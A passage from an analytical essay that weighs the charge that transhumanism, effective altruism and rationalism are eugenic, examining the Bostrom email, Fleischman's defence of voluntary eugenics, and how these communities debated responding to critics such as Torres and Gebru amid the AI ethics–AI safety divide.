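3. Leading members of the movements hold attitudes to race, intelligence and disability like those of the old eugenicists.
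4. The movements' projects harm the kinds of people whom the old eugenicists harmed.

The conclusion is that the movements are eugenic in a sense that should count against them. The genetic-fallacy reply shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise alone, but it doesn't address the other three premises, which the *First Monday* paper also asserts. Someone could reject the claimed historical lineage entirely and still think that embryo selection is wrong or that a movement has a problem with race.

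The first premise is the best supported, at least for transhumanism. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for a programme that would "further the ends of evolution more rapidly", as quoted by Seen & Unseen. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres described early twentieth-century transhumanism as "eugenics on steroids", because its supporters hoped to transcend the human species, not merely perfect it. That is a fair description of Huxley's generation. But Torres had used the same phrase about longtermism in Truthdig two years earlier, and it fits much less well there, since someone can prioritise the distant future without any interest in changing human genes.

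Some longtermists accept part of this history. In a forum post answering earlier attacks on the movement, one called it indisputable that people can tie the effort to avoid existential risk to racist or eugenic precedents, and added that a largely white, Western and male group with plans to fix everything "should raise flags". The same writer thought it farcical to equate transhumanism with eugenics. A movement's ancestry seems to give people a reason to check whether they have inherited a bad assumption, but they then have to examine the assumption itself.

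### Voluntary and coercive eugenics

The second premise depends partly on what "eugenics" means. The word literally means "good birth", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) observes, sounds like a suitable goal for any prospective parent, but its history includes forced sterilisation and the Nazi exterminations. Defenders of enhancement appeal to consent, accepting liberal eugenics but not the coercive kind.

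The evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman made this defence in 2023, partly because of the accusations against Bostrom and effective altruism. Her forum post *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, which first appeared elsewhere as "You're probably a eugenicist", begins with Patrick Stübing, a German imprisoned for a sexual relationship with his sister. Three of their four children had severe health problems. Fleischman says the European Court of Human Rights upheld the German law on eugenic grounds. She puts the chance that a child of siblings will die early or have a severe impairment at more than 40%. A parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of passing it on, she points out, yet nobody would accept imprisoning that parent.

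Fleischman's other examples include routine tests for fetal abnormalities and Dor Yeshorim, an organisation that tests Orthodox Jewish couples before marriage for the risk of diseases such as Tay-Sachs. She also cites sperm banks, which screen donors, and a lesbian couple who sued one for selling them sperm from a man who had hidden his schizophrenia and a prison sentence. Fleischman argues that anyone who approves of such practices is a eugenicist, so "that's eugenics" cannot by itself be an objection to a proposal. She accuses opponents of sliding from an easily defended position, that the state must not kill or sterilise people for their genes, to one that is much harder to defend, that nobody should consider how a policy affects the genes of future generations.

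Stuart Armstrong answered that Fleischman might as well say that most people endorse some form of communism. Many people share values with communists, he argued, but the word also covers a history that includes atrocities, and in practice a word means what most people take it to mean. He expected that people who approve of embryo screening would respond angrily to being called eugenicists. Another member compared Fleischman to a supporter of taxes who hears that taxation is theft and replies that everyone should favour theft. Fleischman answered that the word "euthanasia" had recovered from its Nazi associations and that people now discuss assisted dying more clearly as a result.

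Both sides' arguments depend on what "eugenics" means. If it includes donor screening, Torres is right that transhumanists are eugenicists, but so is nearly everyone, and the label is no longer a condemnation. It remains one if it covers only the historical programmes, but then Torres has to show that transhumanists want something like them. Bentham's Bulldog has to choose between the same definitions when he says that Singer is not a eugenicist. Fleischman lists Singer among the philosophers who have treated eugenics favourably, because Singer thinks parents who would do anything to help a child through upbringing should also be willing to use genetics.

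Consent is a less reliable dividing line than it appears. Fleischman's opening example is a criminal law, so if supporting it makes most people eugenicists, they accept coercive eugenics. (They may also support the law for other reasons, such as preventing abuse within families.) She concedes that coercive and non-coercive measures are hard to separate clearly. In the comments she said that the government should not interfere with people who want children, but she defended Project Prevention, a charity that offers $300 to people who take contraception. She said that most choose a reversible method and that $300 is unlikely to sway anyone who wants a child. Another member quoted the charity's founder as saying that the women it pays are "literally having litters of children", and doubted that the founder had their interests at heart. Torres also notes in Truthdig that Savulescu, one of the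 best-known defenders of enhancement, once argued that "moral bioenhancement" should be mandatory.

The LessWrong post *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* goes further and argues that coercion was never the moral core of the old eugenics, since most eugenicists did not specifically set out to coerce anyone. A promise to avoid coercion is therefore too shallow an answer. This seems right, because most people would object to a state that paid only white couples to have children, even though it would force nobody. Defenders of enhancement also have to say who decides which traits are better. Many transhumanists would answer that each parent does, which rules out a state programme but still allows millions of parents to make the same choice.

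### Race, intelligence and the Bostrom email

The third premise rests on particular people, and the most damaging evidence is Bostrom's 1996 email. In an argument about candour, Bostrom gave the sentence about Black people's intelligence as an example of "unabashed objectivity" that would be badly received outside the mailing list. He also said that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. Sandberg responded in 2023 that the words did not reflect the man he had known for 25 years, and that the email had become "significantly more offensive" as the culture changed. Many people objected, and one who had been a student in Britain in the mid-1990s wrote that the email was just as offensive then.

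Torres wrote in Truthdig that a single statement should not define a career, and that a good apology shows understanding and remorse and takes concrete steps to put things right. Bostrom said that he had donated to GiveDirectly and the Black Health Alliance, but Torres thought Bostrom cared more about publicity than about the harm, and found it hard not to conclude that he still believed what he wrote in 1996. Bostrom declined to withdraw the claim when he left the genetic question to others. That is a fair reason to criticize his apology, but it doesn't establish what he now believes.

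*Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023), a post on the disability scholar's blog Biopolitical Philosophy, argues that the reporting on the email missed the larger point. *Vice* mentioned that the list was a gathering place for transhumanists but did not discuss transhumanism's connection with ableism, which the post calls inseparable from white supremacy.

Under Brennan's essay, the member who had explained the charge as one about transhumanism added that some prominent effective altruists hold stronger views. The examples were Bostrom's email and his remarks on "dysgenic" trends, the blogger Scott Alexander's apparent sympathy for influencing who has children, and Singer's argument that parents may kill a disabled newborn in order to replace it with a child who is not disabled. Someone else defended them:

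- Bostrom had made it his job to consider every existential risk, however implausible, including demon-summoning, so it was reasonable for him to write a little about dysgenics.
- Alexander was not hiding a plan. He was unsure whether any large programme to influence reproduction would be a good idea even in a world without genetic engineering on the way.
- Singer's argument concerned the happiness of the child and the parents and had nothing to do with the gene pool, since many of the disabilities he had in mind are unlikely to be inherited.

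The defence of Bostrom works for the 2002 paper, where the topic is one item in a long list and, as the first member acknowledged, one Bostrom did not think very important. It is weaker for the 2017 chapter, in which he and Sandberg returned to the topic. The defence of Singer is correct about the definition of eugenics, but it will not satisfy a disabled critic, whose complaint is that Singer gives some lives less protection than others, whether or not that counts as eugenics.

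Alexander's case is harder to settle from the exchange. The dialogue it refers to, Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, opens with a character saying that Islam isn't bad just because it inspired Osama bin Laden, and that eugenics isn't bad just because it inspired the Nazis. A character's speech is poor evidence of the writer's opinion, but Torres has more direct evidence. Truthdig quotes a leaked email in which Alexander called "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, "probably partially correct", and a blog post in which he wrote that a dysgenic trend was real but too slow to be apocalyptic.

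Other items in the same article are weaker. Yudkowsky wrote a ten-part plan for a eugenics programme in 2012, but someone had asked him how he would design one and told him to be creative. In 2019 he worried about falling IQ scores in Norway, but said that immigration and dysgenic reproduction were not the cause. Torres also reports that MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom and Yudkowsky appeared on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had used it to promote Charles Murray's work. Here the objection about guilt by association does apply, because appearing on a podcast doesn't commit a guest to the host's views on race and shows at most that the guest was willing to appear despite them.

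Some effective altruists see a pattern in the separate cases. In 2024 one of them wrote on the forum that they were ashamed to admit their affiliation in polite society. The post listed Bostrom's email and apology, a letter of intent that the Future of Life Institute had apparently sent to a far-right Swedish foundation, and the decision by Manifest, a forecasting conference, to host Richard Hanania, who had once written under a pseudonym against interracial marriage. The writer said that each might have an innocent explanation, but that no other community they had belonged to kept having to explain such things. They suspected this was one reason so few Black people join, and wanted the forum to ban discussion of racial differences in IQ, which has no bearing on the movement's causes. One reply said that readers could downvote bad posts, and that effective altruism should follow universities,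 which tolerate speakers many of their scholars find obnoxious. Another said that effective altruism was a social movement, not a university debate.

In October 2024, Mathers (2024) passed on a warning from a British anti-fascist organisation's investigation in *Diana Fleischman, Author of Much-Discussed Forum Piece Defending Eugenics*. Fleischman worked part-time as the podcast host for *Aporia*, which Mathers described as a magazine run by far-right activists who present it as more moderate than it is. Mathers did not ask anyone to reject Fleischman's arguments, probably agreed with much of her post, and cautiously favoured genetic enhancement in the long term. But Mathers thought that among people who actively promote it, the walls between a well-meaning contrarian and a neo-Nazi activist "seem to get very thin". Jeff Kaufman, another forum member, pointed out that the *Aporia* article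 the investigators mentioned was the essay the forum had already discussed, so it should not count as a second offence. Mathers agreed, but noted that the article was not Fleischman's only connection with the magazine.

Mathers's warning is a sensible use of association. A person's employer doesn't make their argument false, but knowing who it is can help readers decide which claims to check and see what the argument may be leading them toward. Similarly, the record on the third premise is strong evidence about a few prominent people and about a tolerance that some members themselves find disturbing, but weak evidence of what most effective altruists or rationalists believe.

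### Who bears the cost

Torres's largest claim about effects, made in Truthdig, was that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be "more or less indistinguishable" from what the old eugenicists hoped for, with less liberty, more inequality and a more entrenched white supremacy. Nobody has carried out such a programme, so evidence about its effects has to come from smaller cases.

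One is the shift of money that the reader described in a comment on Brennan's essay. The retraction conceded that this was not Torres's argument, but it may still be a good one. The reader's worst example was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that effective altruists bought for conferences. Members had argued about the same issue in the earlier thread on racist and eugenic precedents. One said that work to prevent human extinction benefits a great many non-white people, alive now and in the future. Another replied that how humanity survives also matters, since the survival of a few rich, mostly white people in bunkers would be little comfort to everyone else. The first member objected that this was hypothetical and asked what longtermists had actually done to harm a particular group. The answer was that many people who used to work on or donate to global health had moved to other causes.

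Poor people alive today lose out when longtermists move their money to other causes, and whether future benefits outweigh that loss depends on how much future people count. But it is strange to call this eugenics, since nobody is selecting for anyone's genes. The first member also noted that almost nobody devotes all their efforts to the global poor, so if longtermists were wrong to move their money, nearly everyone else would be in the wrong too. The objection is better put as one about fairness, which a critic could support by showing who gained and who lost when the money moved.

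The more direct worry concerns disabled people. When the LessWrong post *Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* proposed a new word for voluntary eugenics, one commenter asked how people would stay free in practice to refuse the technology. The commenter imagined a teacher saying in disgust that a neurodivergent child should have been "deselected", which would put social pressure on parents even if no law forced them to do anything. Fleischman answers a related objection, that selecting against a disability expresses contempt for people who have it. She argues that nobody thinks pregnant women should drink so that there will be more disabled people for society to care about, and that Israel combines widespread prenatal testing with support for disabled people after birth. Israel shows that the two can coexist, but they might not in a country with a weaker welfare state,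 where parents who declined a cheap test might have to pay for the consequences themselves.

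## Whether and how to engage the critics

Some rationalists and effective altruists answered the charges, while others asked whether answering would do any good. They disagreed about whether Gebru and Torres would ever listen, and about how journalists, academics and other onlookers would interpret a reply or silence. Some wanted to win the critics over, some to ignore them, and others to rebut them in public or attack Torres's credibility.

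The dispute was part of a wider quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. People in AI ethics, such as Gebru, mostly study the harm that existing systems do, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, while people in AI safety mostly worry about future systems that escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing until he went to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other".

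### Conciliation

In *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, King (2023) urged LessWrong readers to meet the critics with "understanding and kindness". He called them "contra-TESCREAL" rather than "anti-TESCREAL" because he saw them as people who disagreed with him, not as enemies. He argued that people in AI safety and AI ethics share most of their values. He wrote that most safety people care about social issues, and that Yudkowsky had once proposed zero tolerance for police killings of unarmed people. Most ethicists, he reasoned, would presumably agree that a machine that turned everyone into paperclips would be worse than today's social problems. King concluded that the two sides clash because they disagree about how likely the singularity is, and that they also misread each other's ways of arguing.

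He then emailed Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, her co-author on a well-known paper about the dangers of large language models. He praised that paper in his email to Gebru and an editorial against AI hype in his email to Bender. He told both that he valued their work even where he disagreed, and that he was sad people in his community had treated them harshly. He published the emails and invited readers to send similar ones, partly because he feared other rationalists were sending hostile messages. Many of the critics had said they feared for their physical safety, and he wanted the community to show more empathy for that fear.

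One commenter liked the aim but warned that a suspicious reader could find the emails backhanded, overly familiar or condescending. King had also suggested that rationalists openly join AI ethics groups, as many had joined AI companies, because it would be good to make such groups "more rational". The commenter thought this might look like a plan for infiltration, even if the newcomers were open about it. That worry is understandable, although King also thought that safety people could learn from research on bias. The commenter expected joint work on surveillance, predictive policing and misinformation to achieve more than friendliness.

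Trying to conciliate critics can also tempt people to say things they don't believe. After Gebru attacked longtermism in an earlier Twitter thread, one effective altruist replied warmly that of course people should work on the present harms of technology too. An EA Forum member objected that this was not obvious, since those harms might matter far less than poverty, factory farming or extinction. The member doubted that Gebru would ever be satisfied and preferred "a polite but firm defense of our views".

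King's argument about shared values is weaker than it looks, because people can agree about which outcome would be worst and still disagree about who is doing harm now. Three months before Torres introduced the acronym, Gebru (2022) accused the movement of creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. In the Truthdig conversation, she said its members were "actually preventing me from doing my job" and people were now wasting their time trying to get rid of longtermism. She also thought it ridiculous to put a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence ahead of everything else, so King was right that probabilities are part of the disagreement. But someone who thinks a movement is causing harm has little reason to change her mind because one of its members is polite. Gebru does not appear to have answered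 King publicly.

Another LessWrong reader offered a more promising account of what the two sides share. On this account, the ethicists accept that a powerful agent could harm everyone by pursuing the wrong goal. They think competing companies already do this, and they suspect that talk of extinction is meant to distract them from their own causes. If that is right, safety people could show good faith by taking those causes seriously, which would take more effort than sending an email.

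### Silence

Several commenters under King's post thought any effort would be wasted. One called Gebru and her friends "a tiny corner of the internet", probably fewer than ten people, who would never argue in good faith. Another asked whether anybody had seen Gebru publicly engage in a charitable way with someone she disagreed with. A third feared that conciliatory gestures would only let the critics claim that even rationalists thought they had a point, and recommended ignoring them as one would ignore trolls.

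A later comment called the "tiny corner" judgement "quite obviously wrong". The commenter thought more olive branches would have been better, if only to show that people in AI safety had tried to be nice. This is a reason to be kind even if Gebru never changes her mind, because other people are watching. Even a few critics can reach a large audience if newspapers quote them, as the quick spread of the acronym had shown.

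The best argument for silence came from an EA Forum member who asked how much loud people matter. The member doubted that many people were both susceptible to a culture of sneering and likely to be useful to the movement one day. People who want to improve the world and are willing to examine their own goals, the member argued, would see through hostile pundits on their own and look for better sources. That may be true of people with time to read the originals, but it is less likely to be true of an official whose only contact with effective altruism is a newspaper article that quotes Torres.

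### Public rebuttal

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement, signed by many leading researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards the forum member JWS complained of growing hostility on Twitter, most of it from the ethics side. JWS blamed effective altruists' silence about Torres for the acronym's spread among academics, and compared the situation to a game in which one player keeps cooperating while the other keeps defecting. JWS asked to be talked out of this pessimism, but proposed several steps:

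- Object openly to bullying, so that others who privately dislike it feel able to speak.
- Notice which criticisms are gaining ground in neighbouring fields, and correct mistakes for the benefit of people reading along.
- Answer Torres publicly.
- Consider legal or institutional action in the most severe cases, such as calling someone a eugenicist when it is obviously false.

Brennan's essay in *Asterisk*, a year later, was a rebuttal of roughly this kind.

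Another member replied that people who sue nearly always end up looking bad. The member thought correcting false statements was fine, but said that prominent effective altruists really do hold some of the views that critics highlight, and that most people would find those views alarming however well anyone explained them. The member gave the example of a podcast interview in which MacAskill discussed a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the number of people who will ever live and a 49% chance of destroying everyone. The gamble raises the expected number of people by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so anyone who cares only about that number should accept. MacAskill thought it would be hard to defend the view that such gambles are never worth taking, though he said he would want noticeably better odds himself.

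JWS answered that this changed the subject from the critics' behaviour to the implications of utilitarianism. That was true, but the exchange also shows that rebuttal has limits, because correcting misquotations doesn't make accurate quotations less frightening.

In a later discussion, one member argued that more pushback could have kept Torres from gaining such wide influence, including an appearance in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Another replied that rebutting Torres would not have prevented the hostility, because people worried about present harms thought the AI safety community was ignoring those harms and making them worse. This member said that hardly anyone concerned with existential risk had supported Gebru when she lost her job at Google, and that OpenAI, started by someone with such concerns, had set off a race that was already producing scams and plagiarism. The first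 member agreed that supporting Gebru would have been an easy way to show solidarity, and thought that she and Torres might then never have become allies.

Gebru's account supports part of this. She told the Truthdig audience that she had disliked effective altruism when she first heard of it, more than ten years earlier, because it treated people in the abstract instead of connecting with those nearby. She could avoid its members then, but she decided to write about them after they became central to funding and building AI. Support over her dismissal might have softened her view, but better rebuttals of Torres would not have addressed her original objection to the philosophy or her later objection to its influence.

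### Torres's credibility

In May 2024 an anonymous member posted *Émile P. Torres’s history of dishonesty and harassment* on the EA Forum, about 18 months after it was published under the pseudonym Mark Fuentes. The article accuses Torres of harassing people, misrepresenting scholars and using false identities online. Torres disputes it and accuses effective altruists of harassment, and the claims on both sides remain contested. The post nevertheless received about 250 karma, the forum's vote score.

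Readers can check some of the article's claims without trusting its author. Torres had quoted Häggström as "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking Bostrom's reasoning about tiny reductions in existential risk literally. The quotation omits the start of the sentence, where Häggström writes that it is "hard to find any flaw" in that reasoning and that he is inclined to accept it in the abstract. Torres was right that Häggström worried about politicians, but someone who read only the shortened quotation would wrongly conclude that he rejected the argument.

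Members disagreed about how much a critic's conduct should matter. A philosopher wrote that Torres could be raising important concerns even if many of the complaints about Torres were true. He feared that dislike of Torres had made the community less willing to hear any criticism about racism. He noted that philosophers still use a good ranking of university departments while warning students not to deal with the person who runs it. One person replied that Torres had been so hostile that nothing good could come of engaging. Another argued that a bad enough record of unfair quotation justifies ignoring a critic, because nobody should have to check every citation. But this person thought work vetted by a reputable publication might still deserve a response.

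That last position seems the most sensible. A record of misleading quotations is a good reason for caution, because readers have to take a quotation on trust unless they look it up. But they can judge an argument without knowing anything about the person who made it. On this view, the paper Gebru and Torres published in the journal *First Monday* would deserve an answer even if every accusation against Torres were true.

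The post also revived the argument over whether to ignore critics. One member wished that the post had received fewer votes and wanted the community to agree to make Torres irrelevant. Another accepted that ignoring bad-faith critics is usually right, since people who debunk the flat-earth movement for fun have mainly made it better known. But this member pointed out that major media outlets already quoted Torres as an authority, so silence would make it harder for curious readers and future editors to find out what was wrong with Torres's claims.

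The author's use of a pseudonym also raised doubts. The author claimed only a slight connection with effective altruism, and one reader offered to have a trusted person confirm this privately. The author refused, saying that any disclosure was risky and that their identity was irrelevant to the evidence. The reader concluded that the author probably had a substantial history with the movement. Several other readers thought the article was largely accurate, including one who had looked for errors but admitted not looking very hard.

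In *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous*, Torres says the article relies on people with records of bigotry and trolling, omits context, and quotes drafts that Torres had decided not to publish. Torres calls it part of "a coordinated campaign of harassment, defamation, and threats". Most of the reply concerns who wrote the article. Torres points to an earlier piece, under another pseudonym, containing screenshots identical to ones a member had posted on the EA Forum and deleted the same day. Torres takes this and other coincidences as evidence that a well-known effective altruist was responsible. The identical screenshots suggest a common source, but anyone who saved them that day could have used them later. The pseudonymous author denies having contacted or threatened Torres.

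Torres answers the charge of misrepresentation by saying that the disputed essays are full of links and long quotations, and that other scholars have made the same criticisms in peer-reviewed work. Neither point explains why half of Häggström's sentence is missing. A forum reader who broadly sided with Torres found Torres's reports of violent threats plausible, but thought that the conduct described in the article made it harder for people to criticise effective altruism's real flaws.

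### Working together

Forum members also considered cooperating with the critics on present harms, in case rebuttals and kind words were not enough. One imagined a council in which 30% of the members worry about present harms and 30% about extinction, so that neither group can pass anything alone but together they have a majority. Others asked what cooperation would mean in practice. Effective altruists choose causes by comparing them, so money for AI ethics would have to do more good than the same money spent on bed nets or AI safety, unless its real purpose was to buy goodwill. One proposal was to stop arguing about whether AI is a "stochastic parrot" or nearly superintelligent, and to oppose the concentration of power through AI in either case. A member objected that most people worried about extinction think the difference matters a great deal and would have to pretend it didn't.

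A member who had co-written papers with a researcher on the ethics side suggested outside oversight of large technology companies. An AI ethics institute had argued that European law should treat general-purpose AI as high-risk, and the member thought an AI safety organisation could almost as easily have published the same thing. The member saw no need to convert the fiercest critics first, and said some "hardcore" safety people were just as immovable in their view that work on justice and bias was a waste of time.

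This qualifies Häggström's finding that, in the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He had expected each field to accuse the other of stealing attention. He works mainly on safety, and says that colleagues there almost never complain about ethicists' actual work. Money may explain some of the difference, because people in a well-funded field have less reason to ask others to be quiet.

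Häggström also questions whether attention to AI safety really comes at the expense of AI ethics. He cites a study finding that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after the risk of human extinction from AI had become front-page news. In an experiment he cites, people who read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of tackling the problems that AI ethicists study. He does not consider either result conclusive, and the first can't show what would have happened without the publicity about extinction, but both give some reason to doubt that one field must gain at the other's expense.

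*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, either AI safety or AI ethics. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Removing the 200 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within a camp to about 90%. Cooperation between the camps therefore depends on a few people, who could retire or fall out. But specialists in any subject tend to write with one another, so the separation does not necessarily reflect dislike.

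Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for hostility more directly, using a language model to sort 3,555 papers by how much each engaged with the other field and whether it combined the two fields' concerns. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, and these came disproportionately from AI ethics. Another 72 acknowledged the other field without engaging with it substantively, and 59 tried to build on both. The remaining papers, 95% of the total, fell under "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description seems too strong for many of these papers, since the category includes any paper that never mentions the other field, and a technical paper on biased image recognition may have no reason to discuss extinction. The low number of hostile papers suggests that the arguments on Twitter were a poor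 guide to the two fields as a whole.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with problems that both fields already study, such as transparency and weak governance, without first trying to reconcile their philosophies. They acknowledge that confrontation can be useful because it can expose how money shapes a debate and whose evidence people take seriously. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also thought the fields' goals were compatible. But one said that at a conference intended to unite them, "the safety groups have money and presence", and another called the opportunities for cooperation there superficial.

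Shared problems may not be enough to persuade every critic to cooperate. In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* blamed the AI safety community's "deep ties to eugenics" for making anti-Blackness harder to address. A researcher who believes this will want the community to deal with its history before they work together on transparency.
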